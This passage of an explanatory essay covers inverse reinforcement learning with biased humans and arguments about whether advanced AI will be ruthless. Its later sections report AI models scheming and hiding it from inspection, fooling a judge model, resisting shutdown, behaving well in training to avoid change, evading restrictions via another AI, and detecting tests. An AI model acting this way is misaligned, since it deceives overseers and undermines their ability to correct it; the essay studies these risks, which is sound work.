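He adds that long-term consequentialism "makes the world go round" but isn't what the typical person does for most of their waking hours. As evidence, he says that people watch television, which ruthless power-seekers would not do. One reader replied that stories may be useful to an intelligent agent. The time diaries confirm that people watch a lot of television, but they can't show whether the stories are useful.

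### Shard theory

Another explanation is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. It describes human values as many separate influences on choice, called shards. Each forms when a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and later becomes active in similar situations. A child who enjoys juice acquires a shard that makes her look for juice when she sees the fridge. Later she acquires shards for her friends, her dog and being honest. If she considers a plan to advance her career by betraying a friend, the value she places on the friend counts against it. On this view, people aren't ruthless, because they have many values rather than a single goal.

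Byrnes finds this unsatisfying as an explanation of human behaviour. Having several goals isn't enough to make an agent considerate. Suppose it wants both X and Y, and each brings diminishing returns:

U = log X + log Y

If an hour of effort produces one unit of either of two things an agent values, an agent with ten hours will spend five on each. It would also be equally willing to trample on other people for both. A theory can explain restraint only if some of a person's values concern other people or how she treats them. Shard theorists can reply that people have such values because children grow up among others whose company and praise they enjoy. But this reply brings social rewards back into the explanation, so the two theories may differ less about people than they appear to.

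Another difficulty for shard theory is that people often want to be consistent. They try to stick with one career or partner, and a collection of separate influences wouldn't obviously produce this desire. A defender could answer that people find consistency hard, and may have learned to value it from their culture.

### People with weak social motives or great power

If social motives restrain people, those who largely lack them should behave more ruthlessly. People with strong psychopathic traits do tend to be callous, and they seem to value close friendship less than others do. But they also tend to be impulsive, which someone optimising for long-term outcomes would not be, so weak social restraint doesn't by itself make a person plan for the long term.

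Byrnes attributes their impulsiveness to low bodily arousal, which leaves them bored and looking for thrills. His theory suggests another possible reason. If approval normally sustains long plans, someone who doesn't feel it should struggle to stick to them. The evidence may also be unrepresentative, because people who are both callous and careful are less likely to end up in prison or in a study. Byrnes describes a former boss, who now heads research at a major American university, as a high-functioning sociopath.

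Wanting approval doesn't necessarily make people kind. One commenter on *Social drives 2* reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others, but a strong need to be liked. Byrnes himself points out that most people in history have accepted slavery and massacres, even though they understood that the victims had thoughts and feelings. A slaveholder who cared deeply about approval could get it from other slaveholders.

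Rulers fear punishment less than other people do, so power makes it easier to tell whether that fear was restraining someone. But rulers are not a random sample, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek and win power. Power also changes whose approval a person receives. George Washington was widely admired for giving up command of his army, while a dictator's courtiers may applaud whatever he does. Approval Reward could explain both men's behaviour, so neither case is a strong test of it.

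## Modelling people who are not long-horizon optimisers

One piece of behaviour can fit several motives, which is a problem for any computer system that learns what people want by watching them. A video service can record that someone watched another episode, but not whether she enjoyed it, gave in to it or left the television on out of habit. To infer what she wants from what she does, its designers need a model of how people's wants affect their actions. Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning, because it works back from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The usual model treats people as approximately optimal. According to a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists and machine-learning researchers both still infer preferences by assuming that people are rational.

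### The noisy optimiser

In the standard formula, the probability that a person takes an action, a, rises with its value, Q:

P(a) ∝ exp(λQ(a))

∝ means "is proportional to". Q includes all the action's consequences, however distant. Here λ is the person's degree of rationality, whereas in an earlier section it was the cost of planning. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, she picks it 50% of the time when λ is 0, 73% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 3.

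This works well for random slips, which should be common when two options are nearly equal and rare when one is much better. Economists use the same formula but explain the noise differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists assume that the person chooses perfectly but knows things the observer can't see, such as that she has a headache tonight.

Neither version allows for systematic errors. The formula always makes the best option the most likely choice, so if someone picks one of two options more than half the time, the observer has to conclude that she values it more. More data of the same kind only strengthen that conclusion. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker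 values.

### An evening of television

Suppose a student on a degree course has four free hours each evening. She watches television for 2.6 hours, the American average, and studies for 1.4. An hour of television is 3 units more enjoyable at the time than an hour of study, but each hour of study also brings her degree closer, which is worth D units to her in later years. For simplicity, let λ be 1 and ignore steady discounting.

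She chooses television in 65% of her free hours. If she is a noisy optimiser, then:

3 − D = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62, so D ≈ 2.38

If she is present-biased, later benefits count for only a fraction β of their value when she chooses. With the β of 0.53 that economists estimated from American household finances:

3 − 0.53D ≈ 0.62, so D ≈ 4.49

For the habitual model, suppose that in half of her free hours the sofa prompts her to switch on the television, whatever the degree is worth. Habit then accounts for 50 of the 65 percentage points, and she picks television in only 30% of the hours when she really chooses:

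3 − D = ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85, so D ≈ 3.85

| Model | Value of one hour's study | Value of a degree that takes 1,000 hours | Is it worth more than 1,000 hours of television (3,000)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy optimiser | 2.38 | 2,380 | No |
| Present-biased | 4.49 | 4,490 | Yes |
| Habitual half the time | 3.85 | 3,850 | Yes |

If the first answer is right, a helpful system should recommend more programmes and perhaps ask whether she still wants the degree. If either of the others is right, it should offer to turn the television off.

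The answers also depend heavily on the assumptions. Some experiments on students' choices about tasks estimate β at about 0.82, which makes an hour of study worth 2.90, so television is narrowly ahead again. If habit started 65% of her free hours instead of half, she would be studying whenever she had a real choice, and the degree could be worth any large amount to her. Even the optimal model allows more than one answer. The calculation above treats every hour alike, but a student who enjoys the first hour of television far more than the third could sensibly split her evening and still value the degree highly.

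### Inferring wants and biases together

Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's preferences and biases at the same time. Their program considers many possible people with different tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. The routes cross a simple map with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. Someone who sets out for the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way may have underestimated the temptation, while someone who takes a longer route to the café may have foreseen the temptation and avoided it.

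In one test, an invented person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. A model without present bias infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. A program that allowed for present bias gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, which is barely a majority. Because the person was invented, there was no true preference to check either answer against.

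In another of their experiments, people had to explain a single trip without knowing what the diner believed. They mentioned temptation less often than simple tastes or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. Adding one bias to a model therefore helps only if the observer can also rule out other explanations.

Even if we know exactly how someone discounts the future, we may not be able to infer what they want from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this for people who don't discount at a steady rate. In nearly any setting, a different set of wants would produce exactly the same behaviour but imply a different best course of action for someone who does discount at a steady rate.

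Their example of a gym shows how this can happen. A man divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Joining the gym is worth −1 to him, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30. When he joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he signs up. Once he is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. A second man gets 1 unit of pleasure from joining, finds exercise slightly unpleasant at −1 and gains nothing from it later, so he also joins and goes home without exercising. A friend who wanted to correct for present bias should make the first man exercise and leave the second alone. To tell them apart, the friend could offer to sell each man a pill that gives the benefits of exercise, which only the first would buy.

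### Any wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the person chooses. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function, R, which states what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only her policy, π. For any reward function R, one can define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given, and this pair fits her behaviour perfectly. So behaviour alone places no limit on what she might want. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

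When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't single out the sensible account of a person. The rival accounts of the student are as follows.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Rest and a degree | Fairly well, with some present bias |
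| Nothing | She follows her routine regardless |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the worst option |
| The opposite of rest and a degree | She reverses her wants and then chooses as in the first row |

Any pair has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. The accounts in the middle three rows add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. The account in the last row is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about equally simple, but a system that acted on it would work to deprive her of everything she cares about.

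Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which can't be inferred from observation.

The proof is weaker for the middle three accounts than for the last one. Simplicity favours those three only if the sensible account is clearly longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that the sensible account would have to record a lot of information about which choices are biases. But if people's brains contain something like wants and a planner, it might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. A similar construction would also replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that ever happens, and few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. This reply doesn't rule out the reversed account, which differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs. The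 measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, so it can't reliably separate accounts that are so close in length.

One might also object that people work out each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. On that view, the result doesn't rule out building a system that infers preferences, but the builders have to write those assumptions down, and nobody yet knows how to state them fully.

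*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one such assumption, that people make good use of limited time and thought, as in the resource-rational account. This would rule out a student who reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted a related idea, partly because it seemed extremely difficult to put into practice and partly because it assumed that people share evolution's goals. The second doubt applies only if one defends biases as good design for our ancestors' surroundings, which this assumption doesn't require. But the assumption is too weak to settle the television example, since watching out of habit might save the student effort whether an hour of study is worth 2.38 or 3.85.

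### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether people have fixed preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they model a decision in three stages. The student first evaluates each option separately, perhaps judging television restful and funny and the degree a source of security and pride. She then weighs these values against each other, if she can, and finally decides. She may never have worked out how much rest a secure career is worth, in which case D has no true value for a system to discover.

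They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A study assistant would then work out what a good tutor would do at nine in the evening, instead of estimating D. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes that AI systems use quick approximations of what the affected people would agree to.

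This may already describe the part of chatbot training in which raters compare pairs of answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains Zhi-Xuan's view that the raters are judging whether an answer meets certain standards, and that their choices don't reveal what users truly prefer. But IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, reports that most widely used systems still rely on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values.

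The best objection to this proposal is that it makes the inference harder. An observer who couldn't separate wants from planning now has to separate evaluation, weighing and deciding, using the same behaviour as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and suggest that language models could supply the meanings of words such as "helpful". That would help with the concepts, but less with how a particular person applies them, because people's explanations of their own behaviour can be wrong. For example, the students who drank coffee out of habit thought they did so mainly because they were tired.

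Role standards don't remove the need for inference either, since a good tutor would want to know whether the student was resting or avoiding her essay. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences over different time horizons and that it is unclear which should have authority. The student's wish to watch another episode and her wish to graduate may both be genuine, and a standard for tutors would have to favour one.

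### Where the methods stand

The newest methods handle limited foresight better than they handle habit. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their program estimates one set of preferences for each task but uses several planners, which add up rewards over different numbers of steps. It then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

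| Share of actions predicted correctly | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner, limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several planners, fixed mixture within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planners, mixture varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no attempt to infer wants | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the road crossing, most of the improvement over the standard method came from limiting the foresight of a single planner. On the highway, the largest part came from letting the mixture vary with the situation. The new method made better predictions even though the wants it inferred were close to the standard method's, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. No one knows the participants' true wants well enough to say which method inferred them more accurately. The highway planners also looked only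 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they like. They assume that a person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero over time, and prove that an observer can then learn which option is best for her but can't, in general, learn how much she values the others. If a film fan tries many genres and settles on thrillers, a recommender can safely suggest thrillers, but it may be unable to predict how disappointed she would be with a comedy. Under the stronger assumption that her choices come to follow the noisy-optimiser formula, the observer can work out her relative values from how often she chooses each option.

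Robotics researchers also assume limited planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot that infers a demonstrator's intentions by assuming that a boundedly rational planner produced the movements. Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%, in the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. Kim and colleagues note that in this work a model that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with unlimited foresight.

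Neither Kim's method nor Abdel Sadek's includes habits that continue after their outcome has lost its value. If someone takes the same road every day because she always has, a route model could easily misclassify her habit as a preference for that road.

### Choosing a model

The choice should start from the model's purpose. To predict what the student will watch tonight, a designer doesn't need to know what she wants, and imitation may well do best, as it did in Kim's tests. Rawat and Rust add that models without preferences can also predict how people will respond to a change if similar changes have happened often enough before. Preferences become necessary when the change is new, or when someone needs to know whether it would make people better off. Denmark, for example, had taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists had little past variation to learn from, so they estimated drivers'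 preferences and used them to simulate lower taxes.

The designer should then ask which departures from optimality could reverse the answer. Planning depth matters when someone is stepping into traffic but hardly at all when a system is recommending a film. Habit could matter a great deal for the Danish tax, since most Danish savers ignored a cut in their pension subsidy. Whether the system should encourage the student to study depends on both habit and present bias.

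Last, the designer needs data that can distinguish between the remaining models. Data from more ordinary evenings won't help, because all three models already fit 2.6 hours of television. The table shows what each model predicts if something changes, using the values of D calculated above.

| What changes | Noisy optimiser | Present-biased | Habitual half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plans next week's evenings in advance | 2.6 h | 1.2 h | 1.2 h |
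| She spends a week in unfamiliar rooms with a television | 2.6 h | 2.6 h | 1.2 h |
| She learns that each hour of study is worth 1 unit more | 1.6 h | 2.1 h | 2.3 h |

Asking her to plan ahead separates the noisy optimiser from the other two, and a change of rooms separates habit from present bias. It would take many evenings to tell those two apart using better news about the degree, because their predictions differ by only about ten minutes. None of these tests shows that her advance plan deserves more weight than what she wants at nine o'clock. Giving the plan more weight is a normative assumption, which the designer has to make openly or ask her to make.

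Without such data, it is safer to keep all three models and look for an action that is reasonable under each. For example, the system could offer the student a time limit that she sets and can cancel the next day. If she really does prefer television, she can decline the offer in a few seconds.

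## Judging what human behaviour shows about advanced AI

A designer who treats people as optimisers can badly misjudge what they want. But Byrnes thinks it will be roughly right to treat superintelligent AI as an optimiser, and he expects such AI to be ruthless unless researchers discover how to prevent it.

### From impressive feats to ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes makes a five-step argument about an AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms.

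1. An AI that acted at random would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that bring about what it wants. The other is imitative learning, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know.
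4. A superintelligence has to go far beyond that, so it must rely on consequentialism.
5. Algorithms that search for whatever maximises an objective are ruthless by default, so a superintelligence will be ruthless too.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learn by predicting human text. Byrnes thinks nearly all their abilities come from this, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate aren't. He therefore doesn't treat their good behaviour as evidence against his forecast. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns in a more brain-like way, but thinks a language model modified to reach superintelligence would become ruthless too.

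He bases the fifth step partly on the experience of researchers who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant. Those agents often found loopholes in their objectives. He thinks a design that is both powerful and considerate probably exists, because people manage to be both, but that nobody yet knows how to build it.

### Did consequentialism build civilisation?

Byrnes supports the third and fourth steps by claiming that consequentialism built the modern economy. He argues that people can't have developed science and industry by imitation, because nobody had given them training data on either. He credits reinforcement learning and planning in the brain instead.

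Byrnes proposes a similar test for AI. Suppose someone sealed millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and they came out with as much new science and technology as people have produced. The AIs would have needed a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only results could have guided them for so long, because otherwise their errors would have piled up.

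A rival explanation is that people rarely deliberate about distant results, and that culture preserves the occasional improvement. One reader argued that much of people's advanced thinking uses methods they copied from others. Suppose each generation of boatbuilders copies its parents' boats and happens on one change that makes them 1% faster. After 100 generations the boats are 2.7 times as fast:

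1.01^100 ≈ 2.7

None of these builders needed to think beyond the next few voyages.

Byrnes answered this reader with the example of Bob, a mathematician who becomes less likely to try a proof strategy on similar problems after it fails. He says people gain and use all expertise by learning from results in this way. The boatbuilders fit his description too, since they kept the changes that worked.

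But Bob learned from a result that arrived the same day, so this kind of consequentialism is much broader than reasoning about results months or years away. Human history is good evidence that progress requires people to learn from results, but weaker evidence that it requires many people to plan far ahead. Some achievements, such as landing on the Moon, clearly did require this.

If rare deliberation has had such large effects, more frequent deliberation could have larger ones. The text-message study suggests that people spend about 36 minutes a day thinking about anything more than a year away. An AI could do this all day, and Amodei expects companies to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful model at 10 to 100 times human speed.

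### Other sources of competence

Readers suggested other ways for an AI to become highly capable, such as thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on its own best answers. Byrnes replies that some of those answers would be wrong, and that later reasoning would build on the mistakes. He admits that companies are probably trying this already and that the results will show who is right.

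Engineers could also build a large conventional program that consults a language model at many points and stores what it learns as notes. Byrnes compares this to trying to invent linear algebra using a series of workers who have never seen it, where each worker is fired after an hour. Nobody would have time to understand the notes well enough to add anything, however good the notes were.

These replies are about what language models can't do, and some evidence now counts against them. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and they have since solved several famous ones. So AI can already discover things nobody knew, at least where a computer can check the answer. Byrnes could reply that a proof is a small step compared with developing new fields over centuries. He could also say that reinforcement learning, rather than imitation,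 made the proofs possible. In that case, AI would have made important discoveries by pursuing a goal that is met when someone checks the proof, which doesn't require a long horizon.

Another reader pointed out that companies now use more reinforcement learning in training language models. This might produce an AI that pursues goals effectively but still has humanlike goals, so the choice between imitation and consequentialism may be less stark than the second step suggests. Byrnes says he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation of people, and it turned out not to be ruthless.

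### Could a good character last?

AI companies use character training to make a model follow written principles, such as honesty. One reader proposed continuing this training for as long as the AI keeps learning, and thought the AI would more likely than not stay nice. The reader also noted that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

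Byrnes thinks character training works only because the model has learned from human writing that people who promise to be honest usually are. As the AI learns more from results, it depends less on that writing, so there is less reason to expect the training to work. If a company has a fixed copy of an earlier model judge the AI's behaviour, he expects the AI to learn to fool the judge if the training is strong, and to drift too far for correction if it is weak.

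The disagreement is partly about proportions. Suppose an AI starts with one unit of training on human text and adds one unit of training on results each year. After nine years, human text makes up only 10% of the total, and its share keeps falling. If the company reserves a tenth of each year's training for character, human text and character training together never fall below 10%, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. People keep many of their values through decades of learning from results. Byrnes attributes this to innate social rewards, such as Approval Reward, that keep operating throughout life. On his account, an AI would need something equally lasting.

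### Would selection favour trustworthy AI?

Another reader argued that people became trustworthy because evolution favoured those who seemed to be good allies. People read each other well, and someone who only pretended to care about her friends would have to keep track of both her real motives and her pretended ones. AI companies could also select for trustworthiness, with better tools, because they can inspect a model's internal workings and test it in invented situations.

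Byrnes answers that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss the plot of a television show and then its actors. He thinks lying tires most people for emotional reasons, which a ruthless AI wouldn't share. He expects that if inspection revealed that a model was scheming, retraining it from scratch would produce another schemer, and training it to pass the inspection would teach it to hide its scheming.

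His point about retraining assumes that training nearly always produces schemers, which is what the reader disputes. If only one model in five were a schemer, a company could discard the bad ones. His point about hiding still applies. Suppose 20 of 100 models are schemers, and inspection catches 18 of them without flagging any honest ones. About 2% of the 82 models that pass are schemers. If the models learn to hide so well that inspection catches only two, about 18% of the 98 that pass are schemers.

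Byrnes also argues that a ruthless agent can copy whatever makes an honest agent successful, and can stop when honesty no longer helps it. Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, since it produced people who really do love their friends and children. Byrnes's explanation is that evolution had no way to build a direct drive to have many grandchildren, and that people plan too poorly for ruthlessness to work well, a point he also makes in his account of Approval Reward. He doesn't expect a superintelligence to plan that poorly.

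### Amodei's objection

Amodei describes a different argument for expecting AI to be dangerous: a model trained on many kinds of task comes to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with most of them. He objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof, and that people who don't build AI underestimate how often neat predictions about it fail.

In his view, a model acquires many humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from the text it is first trained on. Later training mostly selects among these personas and gives the model few entirely new goals. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model needn't work out every method from the desired result. Such a model could write code the way it has learned to, even if it understood that taking over the world would give it more computers for the job. Similarly, many people accept that they would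 earn more in another job but never apply for it.

Amodei still expects some strange AI behaviours to be coherent, persistent and destructive. He thinks they needn't come from seeking power as a means to something else. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

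One objection to Amodei is that an AI that never seeks power will be less effective than one that does, so somebody will eventually build one that does. This is a serious worry about what people will choose to build, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an AI by default. Another objection is that Amodei's evidence comes from existing models, and a more capable successor might pursue its aims more consistently.

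### Carlsmith's alternative

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence would take over the world to satisfy them. Carlsmith finds such drives quite plausible. He also accepts that if a superintelligence pursued even slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be nearly worthless to people.

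But he thinks developers don't need to build an AI whose long-term goals anyone would want optimised that hard, and should aim instead for one that follows instructions safely. The most important motives for this are the ones that make it reject opportunities to deceive people or seize power. These motives apply to the AI's own actions, like the motives of the person in an earlier example who wouldn't tell one lie to prevent ten.

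Such an AI could have odd motives and still be safe enough. Carlsmith compares it to software that recognises cats in pictures, which makes mistakes no person would make, particularly on images designed to fool it, but can still be reliable in ordinary use. He also says that when current models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model did so for a strange long-term goal, though he warns that this could change fast.

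The main difficulty is that an AI with any long-term goals may look for ways around its own restrictions. An AI that refused to deceive people might build another AI that deceives them, just as a person who hates touching spiders will pay someone else to remove them. Someone with integrity would regard that as cheating, so restrictions on what an AI does have to extend to what it causes others to do.

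Carlsmith also says his reply doesn't solve the problem of an AI that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed, and doesn't guarantee good behaviour the first time an AI has a real chance to seize power. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives, and hopes to use earlier AI systems to find a better approach.

### What coherence theorems prove

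Some arguments that advanced AI will be ruthless appeal to coherence theorems, which connect consistent choices with maximising. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one. It applies to an agent that can rank any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two conditions on how it treats mixtures of gambles. Such an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This is the model-based calculation from an earlier section, with the agent's utility as the value of each outcome.

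The usual argument against circular preferences is that they can cost people money. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. If she starts with a cherry, she will pay to swap it for a banana, then the banana for an apple, then the apple for a cherry, ending up with the fruit she started with and three pennies less.

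The theorem places no limit on what the agent values. An outcome can include the agent's own acts, so an agent that cares only about never telling a lie can satisfy every condition. So can an exponential discounter that halves the value of a reward for each day it has to wait. To this agent, a reward 30 days away is worth about a billionth of one today:

0.5^30 ≈ 0.000000001

It therefore has almost no reason to gather power for next year. If an outcome can be a whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, just as the student's evenings fitted a wish to do exactly what she did. The theorem also doesn't show that training produces coherent agents, and the fruit buyer loses money only if somebody offers her the swaps.

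People who expect ruthless AI can instead argue that it will plan over long horizons because companies want AI that can pursue a goal for months, and will presumably train it until it can. This argument depends on markets and training, so measurements of real systems are better evidence for it than any theorem.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

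error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. In the table, three invented models estimate a number whose true value is 10.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
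| 7 half the time, 13 half the time | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 half the time, 12 half the time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The third model is far more accurate than the first, even though a larger share of its error is inconsistent.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their errors became. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question, accuracy was similar but the errors in the long attempts were much less consistent.

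Within one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, as expected, so averaging ten would leave a tenth of it. An AI acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

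In the experiment closest to a test of goal-directedness, the researchers trained models to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the target overall, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned what to aim for faster than how to take a long series of steps reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results are evidence against the view that greater capability automatically makes AI more coherent. They are weaker evidence about an AI's goals, because an agent can make inconsistent mistakes while pursuing one aim, like a chess player who tries to win every game but loses in different ways. The researchers also chose tasks in which they believed the training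 objective matched what people wanted. Where it doesn't match, they worry that consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve, which is closer to what Byrnes fears.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a research group that tests AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the group's 2026 update, puts the newer growth rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

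These results are compatible with the rise in error-incoherence. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, a model can make uncorrected mistakes on only about 0.7% of steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, the limit is about 0.07%. A tenfold increase in time horizon therefore requires the rate of uncorrected mistakes to fall about tenfold, but a growing share of the remaining mistakes can still be inconsistent.

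In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities with these tasks. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

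An AI's time horizon measures how long the work would take a person, not how far ahead the AI plans. The nurse in the earlier example gets through six hours of ward work without thinking of any distant aim, and an AI might likewise finish a week's work by taking one sensible step after another. Still, long tasks usually require an agent to keep track of a goal and recover from setbacks, so longer time horizons make it harder to believe that AI will remain too incoherent to pursue anything for long.

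### Low risk for now

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that people didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour.

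METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

If limited capability is the main reason that models are safe, their record so far is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from automated research had also been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

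### From people to machines

Human behaviour disproves the claim that every competent agent is ruthless. People do skilled work largely through habit, plan only a few steps ahead and ignore many chances to improve their long-term position. An AI could in principle be as useful as a person without doing any more long-term optimisation.

An optimist who predicts that advanced AI will resemble people in this respect also has to show that it will share whatever makes people this way. The world's eight billion people are not independent pieces of evidence, because they share one brain design and one evolutionary history. Language models add less independent evidence than they seem to, because they learned from people's writing.

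Some human limits probably apply to machines. Planning takes computing time, so an AI also has reason to reuse old answers. But it doesn't get tired or want leisure, and it has no innate need for approval unless someone builds one in. Developers can also train it on thousands of long projects and keep whatever changes help it finish them. This training will probably produce an AI that looks further ahead than people do if looking further ahead helps, but it may produce good routines instead if those are enough. Success at long tasks isn't enough to show which the AI has learned.

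An AI that planned only for the short term could still do harm. People have driven many species to extinction while hunting for food or clearing land, usually without intending to. An AI trained on many tasks where extra money or computer access helped might form a habit of collecting them, even without a long-term goal. Byrnes agrees that an AI could be callous and cruel towards people without being ruthless.

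Researchers could test AI in a way nobody has managed to test people, by removing a distant benefit and leaving everything else unchanged. They might ask an agent to build up a company's cash for a purchase next year, cancel the purchase halfway through and see whether the agent keeps saving. They could repeat this with thousands of identical copies, telling only half of them about the cancellation. If the agent stopped saving, its behaviour would have depended on the distant purchase. If it continued, it might have a habit of saving or be saving for another purpose, and researchers would need to make a second change to find out which. Byrnes has heard that some language models already detect when people are testing them, so an agent might also stop saving only because it had inferred what the testers wanted.
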